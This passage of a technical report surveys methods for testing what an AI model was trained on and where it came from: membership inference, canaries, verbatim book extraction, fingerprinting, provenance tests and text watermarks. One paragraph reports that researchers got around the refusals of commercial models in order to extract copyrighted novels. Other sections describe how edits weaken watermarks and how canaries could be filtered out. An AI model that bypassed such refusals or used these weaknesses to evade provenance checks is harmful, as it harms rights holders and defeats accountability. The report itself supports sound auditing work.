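| Published checkpoint from before the mid-training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Without a reference model, the best statistic reached an AUC of 0.566, and Min-K% reached 0.527. An outsider testing a closed model would be in this position, or a worse one if the service returned no log-probabilities.

Some types of document are easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Detection again rose sharply with repetition. In a separate set of arXiv papers, the test caught 14% after two exposures, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the last figures rest on only about 100 pairs each.

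Later training weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. By the end of the stage, documents inserted early kept at most about 21% of their peak effect. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then left 89% of the average effect, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The experiment covers one small model, so it can't show how much of this applies to a frontier model.

### The missing counterfactual

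Suppose a publisher finds that a closed model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles. To accuse the developer, the publisher has to show that such a low loss would be unlikely if the article had not been in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody outside the company can do this. The false positive rate that matters is

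FPR = the probability, over models trained on the same data without the text, that the test flags the text

Estimating it would require the developer's full dataset, its training procedure and enough compute to train the model again, probably several times.

As an easier substitute, researchers usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen and count the false positives. But this gives the error rate of one model across many texts, whereas the accusation concerns one text. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which half of the models that never saw a certain text still have a low loss on it, while their loss on every other unseen text is always high. The substitute method gives a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for that text is 50%.

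The other texts also have to be comparable. Nearly all the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv papers, so arXiv papers that neither model had seen gained 0.042 per token, while actual membership added a further 0.023. When the researchers compared 13 of these unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents would not correct this kind of error.

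Rezaei and Liu (2022) found a similar weakness earlier, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Attacks that correctly identified a member often also flagged neighboring examples outside the training set, so a defendant could discredit the test in court by running it on such examples. For text, it is even unclear what counts as a member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that an unseen text may overlap substantially with the training data, and that a lightly edited copy no longer matches the original.

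Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for an arbitrary text that its owner published without preparation, but it doesn't rule out tests that work without the missing model.

### Canaries and copyright traps

A publisher can create its own comparison in advance by adding a random string, called a canary, to what it publishes. The canary might be an identifier on a news article, or text in the page's code that readers never see. The publisher draws it at random from a set of N strings and keeps the others private. After the model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all N strings and ranks them by loss.

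If the canary had no influence on the training data, the model has no reason to prefer it to the other strings, and every rank is equally likely. The probability that it ranks among the k lowest losses is therefore at most

FPR ≤ k / N

With 1,000 possible strings, treating a canary's place in the top ten as evidence of training gives a false positive rate of 1%, and requiring first place gives 0.1%. These rates hold for any model because the probability comes from the publisher's random draw. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked text as evidence, since the watermark's secret key is random in the same way. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues proposed a similar device, called copyright traps, but without the ranking that bounds the false positive rate.

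The bound limits false accusations against the developer but doesn't ensure that the test will detect anything. One exposure had only a faint effect on OLMo 2, so a publisher would probably have to repeat the canary many times, which would make it easier for the developer to find and filter out. The publisher also needs log-probabilities for the ranking, and canaries can't help an author whose book came out years ago.

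### Testing many documents at once

Dataset inference asks whether a model trained on a collection rather than on a single document. Each document contributes a small shift in loss, and the shifts add up while the random variation averages out. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. The standard formula for a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detection then gives

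n ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

or 13 pairs after rounding up. A newspaper with thousands of articles has far more documents than this, so the size of the collection is rarely the obstacle.

Finding proper controls is much harder. Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could compare published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from its drafts in quality and structure, and that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could have chosen Leo Osborne instead. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include Wikipedia and fan sites that mention Harry Potter.

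This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote or discuss a routine technical manual, so its publication would change little else in the training data. Even then, the manual's owner would need unpublished manuals of the same kind and a good reference model, which is unavailable for most closed models.

### Verbatim extraction

If a model outputs a long passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound on the false positive rate, which is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had just two plausible values, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have a one in a trillion chance of a false match. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all the continuations are equally likely. It fails completely if the prompt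 contains the answer, as when the tester asks the model to repeat a sentence.

By convention, researchers require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show why short matches are unreliable. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, which means that about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. They propose calibrating each claim against N unseen texts chosen in the same way:

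p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen texts scores as high as the suspected one, p is 0.001. This limits the false positive rate for texts drawn from the same population, but the test depends on finding unseen texts comparable to the suspected one.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much 14 open models had memorized of 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, gave each model the first half of the window and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

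Most models had memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* by this measure, and for 43% of the book it would produce the exact text at least half the time. Starting from the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated nearly the whole novel. The same procedure, run as a check on books published after the training cutoff, yielded no extractable passages except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one 2025 novel, the most likely passage had a probability 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

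Failing to extract a book is weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. Pythia 12B trained on the same *Harry Potter* novel, but only 0.4% of the text could be extracted from the model, even at a threshold of 1%. Extracting a passage also doesn't show where the model learned it. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it reproduced passages from one that were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A model might also have learned a passage from a pirated library, a review or another model's outputs.

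Closed models call for a different procedure, because testers see only text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in August and September 2025 were:

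| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four training cutoffs, and the procedure failed with every model.

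If a model reproduces thousands of consecutive words from a text, this shows that the text was in its training data in some form. This is about the strongest evidence that outputs can provide, and the tester needs neither log-probabilities nor a reference model. But the method works mainly for books that appear many times in the training data, and the authors who would gain most from proof may have written books that few people copied.

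Extraction can also mislead when researchers count short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 81 books and reports that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words. The original researchers pooled the matches from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and their prompts contained detailed summaries that might give away some of the wording. They also reported no control on unseen books, so it is unclear how much of the coverage is coincidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. These matches show that the models trained on some of the text, but not that they memorized most of it.

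A model can also carry a statistical trace of a training text that it will almost never output, so membership inference can detect texts that extraction misses. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were in the training set. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

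### The training set as a whole

Outputs also give some evidence of when the training data end. If a model without web access can reproduce a long passage from an article published in March 2026, its developer must have collected some data in or after that month. Failure to recall recent articles is weaker evidence that the data end before those articles were published, because the model may have been trained on them before many copies had accumulated on the web.

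A single cutoff date can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected some sources long before the official date, and may update a model without changing the date. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include material from after the official cutoff. A tester would need a separate cutoff estimate for each source.

The languages and subjects a model handles well are a rough guide to what it trained on. Fluent Icelandic shows that the training data included Icelandic, but not how much, since a model can apply what it learned in one language to another. Exact proportions are hard to infer. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the researchers had an almost identical model for comparison, yet they could identify only the dominant source of the inserted text, not the mixture. ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and the model's predictions improved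 most on unseen arXiv papers. But the model improved less on edited Wikipedia pages than on ordinary ones, even though the edited pages contributed more tokens.

None of these methods gives the number of training tokens. In principle, a tester could sample web pages, estimate what share were in the training data and multiply by the size of the web, but a small error in the test's false positive rate could greatly change the estimate. The test for OLMo 2, for example, catches 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It would therefore flag 1% of the sample if the model had seen none of the pages and 3.8% if it had seen them all. If the model had seen none but the false positive rate was actually 1.5%, the tester would conclude that it had seen 18% of the web. The sample would also miss private, licensed and machine-generated data.

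The strength of the membership signal doesn't reveal the size of the dataset either. Hayes and colleagues trained models with 140 million parameters on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets, so a low AUC is consistent with both.

Repetition also complicates this, because D in the compute formula counts a token each time the model processes it. In another of their experiments, one model made a single pass over a dataset and a second made two passes over half of it. Both processed the same number of tokens with the same compute, but the AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second.

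## Recognising a model and the models derived from it

Membership tests compare a model with a text, but an investigator can also compare two models to check whether they are the same or whether one was derived from the other. Derivation is harder to establish because further training changes a model's outputs.

Both kinds of test look for natural fingerprints, which are patterns in a model's outputs that identify it but that nobody planted. Planted fingerprints help only a developer who trained one into the model before releasing it.

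### Identifying a model from eight replies

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. Of the models tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Many models have learned a false name from training on other models' outputs, usually OpenAI's, and a provider can make a model give any name by adding it to the hidden instructions.

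But a wrong answer still helps to identify a model if the model gives it consistently. LLMmap, the paper's tool, sends a service eight fixed queries and passes the replies to a trained classifier. Pasquini and colleagues wanted queries that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its instructions and settings. They started with about 50 candidates and searched for the combination that worked best. The candidates included "Who created you?", harmful requests (because models word their refusals differently), questions such as whether racism is wrong, and sentences that mix several languages.

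LLMmap trained its classifier on 42 models, running each in 75 configurations. These varied the hidden instructions, the randomness of the output, and whether the application supplied retrieved documents or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In tests on configurations with instructions and settings different from those used in training, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three.

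These figures assume that the model is one of the 42. The classifier always picks a name from its list, so it would misidentify any other model. A more flexible version converts the eight replies into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest match in a database that anyone can add models to. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% of the time for models added to the database only after training.

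LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, which it identified about 85% of the time. It mostly confused this model with close relatives such as Smaug, Abacus.AI's fine-tuned version. These are errors in a test of identity, but they also show that a derived model can keep much of its parent's behavior.

### Checking that a service runs the advertised model

A customer who knows which model a service should be running has an easier task, especially if the model is open. The customer can run the published weights, collect replies from both sources and ask whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a standard statistic for this purpose, the maximum mean discrepancy:

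MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

S is the average similarity between two replies to the same prompt, one from each source named in the brackets. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two replies have the same token.

Suppose every reply is a single word. The reference model outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20% of the time, while the service outputs each word half the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two service replies match with probability 0.5, as do one reply from each source. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service ran the reference model, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the discrepancy would be zero.

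The discrepancy between real samples is never exactly zero, so the tester also computes it for many pairs of samples from the reference model. A service fails if its discrepancy is larger than nearly all of these.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, at a false positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. When the researchers substituted a different model, the test always detected the change, except between some Llama models, where it did so about three-quarters of the time.

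Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, with a false positive rate of 1%, so chance should account for fewer than one of the eleven. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

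A failed test shows that outputs differ, but not why. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Perplexity may not have swapped the model, though, because different token-sampling settings could also explain why its replies resembled one another more than the reference replies did.

Other researchers found the test much less useful for detecting compression. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's detection rate for compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Since the test also flags 5% of unaltered models, it usually flagged compressed models about as often as unaltered ones. The same paper found large discrepancies between copies of one model running on different software, even at a reputable provider, so a model might fail the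 test only because of the provider's software.

Gao and colleagues' own results partly support this criticism. They obtained the 77.4% by comparing tokens. Detection was worse when they compared characters, which customers often have to do because many services return only text. Text-based tests are therefore good at catching a provider that substitutes a different model, but a pass is weak evidence that the provider hasn't compressed the right one. Chauvin and colleagues' test detected single steps of fine-tuning, so it is a better choice when a service returns log-probabilities.

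The discrepancy also measures how different two models are. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, those from the same family were more similar than those of the same size. They concluded that similarity depends on factors such as training data rather than on scale. Outputs are therefore useful for tracing a model's family, but two models may be similar because they were trained on the same data, even if neither is derived from the other.

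### Comparing a suspect with unrelated models

No fixed level of agreement proves descent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore measure whether a suspect agrees with its supposed parent more than it agrees with unrelated models. The test has four steps:

1. Collect incomplete sentences whose next word is hard to guess, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate".
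2. Record the most likely next token according to the suspect, the supposed parent and a set of unrelated control models.
3. Calculate the share of sentences on which the suspect agrees with the parent, μ, and with each control model, μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
4. Conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if μ is significantly higher than every one of the control values.

Each comparison in the last step gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the parent had no real advantage over that control. Running many comparisons increases the risk that one will look significant by chance. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next smallest at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

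Suppose an investigator uses 1,000 sentences. The suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 520 of them and with three controls on 490, 350 and 330. The p-values for the controls at 350 and 330 are tiny, but the p-value for the control at 490 is about 0.09, which is above the limit of 0.05, so the test doesn't find descent. With 3,000 sentences and the same rates of agreement, that p-value falls to about 0.01 and the test finds descent. The result therefore depends mostly on the control that most resembles the suspect, and on whether the investigator included it.

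The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from the sharing platform Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion parameters. In this version the test had to pick the parent from a list of candidates. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Results with fewer prompts were:

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1 to 4 billion | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
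|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts helped the test find more derived models but made its positive results slightly less reliable. Strong similarity, which usually comes from descent, shows up with only a few prompts, but the extra prompts also let the test detect weak similarity that has other causes.

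When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to almost 100%. However, they chose the false parents at random. A real accuser would probably suspect a model because it already looked similar, so the false positive rate could be higher in practice.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialized medical and coding models. A medical model will agree more with another medical model than with four general ones.

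Two models that learned from the same data are the hardest case for this test. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models in two versions, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Neither version descends from the other. The two Pythia models with 410 million parameters gave the same next token for 62% of the sentences, while the average for pairs of pretrained models under 1 billion parameters was 33%. If an investigator tested one of them as the other's supposed parent, without a similar model among the controls, the test would probably find descent. The 5% limit on false positives wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only chance in the choice of sentences. Using more sentences would make the wrong verdict more certain.

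### Shared wrong answers

Unrelated models often agree on right answers, so shared wrong answers are better evidence of a connection. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses this idea in a test based on multiple-choice questions. The investigator needs the original model's logits for each answer option, but only text from the suspected derivative. The test therefore suits the original model's developer, or anyone who can download that model.

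Stemma begins by giving the original model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. It presents each question with the answer options in four different orders, so that a preference for option A, for instance, doesn't look like an opinion about the subject. It then keeps the questions that meet three conditions:

- The original chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders.
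- On average, the original gives that answer at least as high a score as any other option.
- An unrelated model chooses that answer less than half the time.

From these, Stemma selects the 40 questions on which the original most strongly favours its wrong answer and the unrelated model chooses it least. The investigator asks the suspect model these questions in all four orders and calculates the share of the 160 replies that match the original's wrong answers.

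Selecting the questions makes a large difference. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated Qwen model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is the number expected from random guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven families, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The derived models came from merging, compression or fine-tuning, including fine-tuning base models on a different model's answers. Stemma's AUC was 0.967. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of the 98 related ones. On a separate set of pairs that included different hidden instructions and settings, it identified 93.5% of related pairs at the same false positive rate.

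Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.556 in the same comparison, barely better than guessing. Most of the gap came from prompt format. Base models received plain text, while most of the suspects received it inside a chat template, the standard wrapping that marks text as a user's message. The template changes the next token even if the weights are almost the same. When every model received plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still caught more related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. An investigator who can reach the suspect only through a chat service cannot remove the template, so the result with mixed formats is more realistic.

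Stemma also addresses the same-data problem better, but not completely. Its benchmark includes three separate Qwen families with similar designs and training methods, and counts matches between them as errors. It doesn't include a pair like the two Pythia versions, which share a design, a size and most of their data.

### Shared mistakes about rare facts

Li looks for shared mistakes using text from both models, so the test also works when both are closed. It uses the 400 questions from tiers 5 and 6 of the memory test, which ask about facts such as the founding date of a small museum. Li calculates

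hallucination similarity = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models got wrong

and leaves out any question that either model declined to answer. Pairs from different companies have a median of zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which apparently share weights, score 0.56. From such cases Li derives three ranges. A score of at least 0.30, together with a large overlap in correct answers, suggests the same base model with at most light changes. A score between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests a common ancestor with substantial further training. Below 0.10, Li treats the models as separate training runs.

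| Pair | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 2 of 15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 3 of 33 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 1 of 48 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 0 of 15 | 0.00 |

The result for Opus 4 and 4.1 agrees with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after pretraining. Most of the other results have no such confirmation, and the counts of shared mistakes are too small for firm conclusions. One more shared mistake would have moved Opus 4.5 and 4.6 into the range for a common ancestor, and one fewer would have moved Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 out of it.

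A low score is also ambiguous. Li finds similarities below 0.10 between successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which would suggest separate training runs, but AI Futures argues that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another. Both could be right if further training replaced most of the old mistakes with new ones. Li acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish a model trained from scratch from one whose base has changed substantially.

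High scores between models from different companies need similar caution. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scores between 0.36 and 0.50 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max. Its weights can't plausibly descend from all four, and Li attributes the scores to Baidu training it on text from several other models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also score 0.38 with each other, based on 21 questions that both got wrong, but a few of the about 14,000 pairs from different companies could score high by coincidence.

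### Using the order of the training data

A developer who kept records of the training run can use a test that distinguishes models derived from its own from models that only share its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases the test on the observation that models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The title refers to a palimpsest, a manuscript on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing.

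Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. A model that somebody else trained independently, even on exactly the same documents, would see them in a different order. Its predictions therefore cannot systematically favor the documents that came late in the first developer's run, unless it has some connection to that run. The test measures

φ = rank correlation between log(p / p₀) and t

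Here p is the probability that the suspect model assigns to a training passage, p₀ is the passage's probability under an unrelated reference model, and t is the passage's position in the original training run. The reference model serves the same purpose as in membership inference.

As with canaries, the false positive rate is known exactly because it depends on a random choice the developer made, so no control models are needed to establish how similar unrelated models usually are.

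The correlation φ is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, its statistical strength is roughly φ × √n standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 passages give about 3.2 standard deviations and a p-value near 0.0008. A million passages give 10 standard deviations and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the clearest failures were small Pythia derivatives that were much worse at predicting ordinary text than their base model, which suggests that fine-tuning had damaged them.

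The test also distinguished between Pythia models trained on nearly the same data. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the full Pile, the p-value was about 10⁻²³ with its own training order and 0.15 with the order of its counterpart trained on the deduplicated Pile. According to EleutherAI's documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was also trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its p-value was 0.91 for that order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the full Pile, so the file is probably mislabelled.

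Few outsiders can run this test, because developers rarely publish the order of their training data. A developer can run it privately on a rival's model, but others would have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party could repeat the calculation. Ideally, the suspect model's service would return log-probabilities, but the researchers also obtained low p-values in simulations where it returned only predicted tokens.

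The test is harder when the original model's developer has only text that the suspect model generated, such as posts from a social media account. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data, and it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. With only two retrained copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely. In experiments with tiny models, this method stopped working once the suspect model's fine-tuning used about 1% as much data as the original pretraining.

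A low p-value shows that the suspect model isn't independent of the original training run. This is slightly weaker than showing that it contains the original's weights, because text from the original model also carries traces of the training order, and a model trained on enough of that text might inherit them.

### Merged models and long further training

Some developers merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging several fine-tuned versions of one base model. A merged model has more than one parent, which is a problem for any test that looks for a single one. When Nikolić and colleagues' test chooses from a list of candidates, it names one as the parent only if that model agrees with the suspect significantly more than every other model on the list does. If two candidates contributed equally to a merged model, neither would meet this condition, and the test would report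 no parent.

Stemma avoids this problem by testing only whether two models belong to the same family, and its benchmark includes a merged model in each of the seven families. But a positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The training-order test does show the direction of descent, because the training order is specific to one run. The fine-tuned models in that study included some that developers had made by averaging weights.

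Extensive further training makes descent harder to detect, but traces can survive more than two trillion tokens of it. OLMo 7B went through its data more than once, in a new order each time. After the first pass it trained on another 544 billion tokens, yet the order of the first pass was still detectable with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A later version, OLMo 1.7, trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass, and the p-value was still below 10⁻⁴. That test needed 256 million tokens of queries, which would cost $640 at GPT-5.4's input price.

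These experiments continued pretraining on the same kind of data, so they don't show how well the traces would survive an equally long period of reinforcement learning or a deliberate attempt to remove them.

### Guesses that developers later confirmed

In two well-known cases, outsiders correctly guessed where a model came from, but the decisive evidence was a technical leak rather than the model's answers.

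In late April 2024, an anonymous model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Many users suspected that it came from OpenAI, partly because its responses named OpenAI as its developer. That was weak evidence, since responses from other companies' models do the same. In early May, two similarly named models appeared, and an error message about usage limits showed that the website was sending requests for one of them to OpenAI's API. About a week later, OpenAI announced GPT-4o and confirmed that it had tested the model on the site under the name im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot.

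In the second case, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from another company's model. A user soon found an internal model identifier that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into that base.

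## Watermarks and fingerprints planted in advance

In both cases, the model's answers were inconclusive until a leak settled the question. A developer who expects to be copied can get better evidence by planting a mark in advance. One kind is a watermark, a statistical signal in the generated text that the holder of a secret key can detect. Another is a planted fingerprint, a secret response that the developer trains into the model.

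A developer who plants a mark can calculate its false positive rate, whereas an investigator using a natural fingerprint usually has to estimate the rate from control models. The planted mark depends on random numbers that the developer drew and kept secret, so an unrelated model can match them only by chance. A publisher can calculate the rate for a canary hidden in its articles in the same way.

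### The green-list watermark

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and its contents change with the window, so no token is always green. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logits of the green tokens, and the model then picks a token as usual. This makes it pick green tokens more often when several tokens would do, but when only one makes sense, that token's logit is usually so far ahead that the model picks it whatever its color.

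Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for a text and count the green tokens. Without a watermark, about γT of the T tokens should be green. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the standard test:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, and z is the surplus in standard deviations. Suppose 80 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.25. Chance alone would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1, so z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9.

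On a normal curve, the probability of a surplus this large is about one in 2 million. But the normal curve is only an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that using it produces more false positives than expected. The exact binomial probability of at least 80 green tokens is about one in 450,000. That figure is exact only if the program colors each token independently, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested green lists of a fixed size.

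Editing weakens the signal. Changing one token also changes the lists for the tokens that follow it, so watermarks with short windows withstand edits better, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. With a two-token window, a token's score is intact only if that token and the two before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, about 0.75³, or 42%, of the scores remain intact. The expected surplus in the example then falls from 30 to about 13, and z falls to 2.1.

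### Watermarks in commercial models

Text watermarks became common in 2026 because of the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2. According to the European Commission, about 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a code of practice on marking and labeling by the end of July.

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products since 2024 with a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. The method draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, scores each using a key and the preceding tokens, and runs a tournament in which higher-scoring candidates advance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that this changes only the source of the randomness used to choose among words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated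 content* lists 19 Claude models that carry the watermark, some released before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably if the user changes the sampling settings.

OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, and the company's test results support this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

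In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compared textGrain with an older scheme that Scott Aaronson proposed. They considered edited texts of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark. The model's freedom of choice, measured as one minus the probability of its most likely token, is n^(−q). For very long texts, a test can find textGrain only if p + q < 1/2, but it can find Aaronson's watermark if 2p + q < 1. With 10,000 tokens and q = 0.4, the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5%. Applied literally, the conditions then require textGrain to survive on about 40% of the tokens, and Aaronson's watermark on only about 6%. Real thresholds at this length would differ, but the gap is a drawback of textGrain for tracing faint marks.

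Watermarking appears to reduce text quality only slightly. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new random seed. On code, correctness fell by three percentage points for one model and by no measurable amount for the other, and detection was close to chance. Google found no significant difference in ratings between watermarked and ordinary text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, but it was evaluating its own watermark.

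Green-list watermarks involve a more direct trade-off between detectability and text quality because they change the model's probabilities. *WaterJudge* (2024) treats the size of the green list and the bias δ as the two settings that control this trade-off. A larger bias makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes the model more likely to produce words that would otherwise have been improbable. Schemes that change only the randomness in sampling avoid this, but with a single fixed key they make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike.

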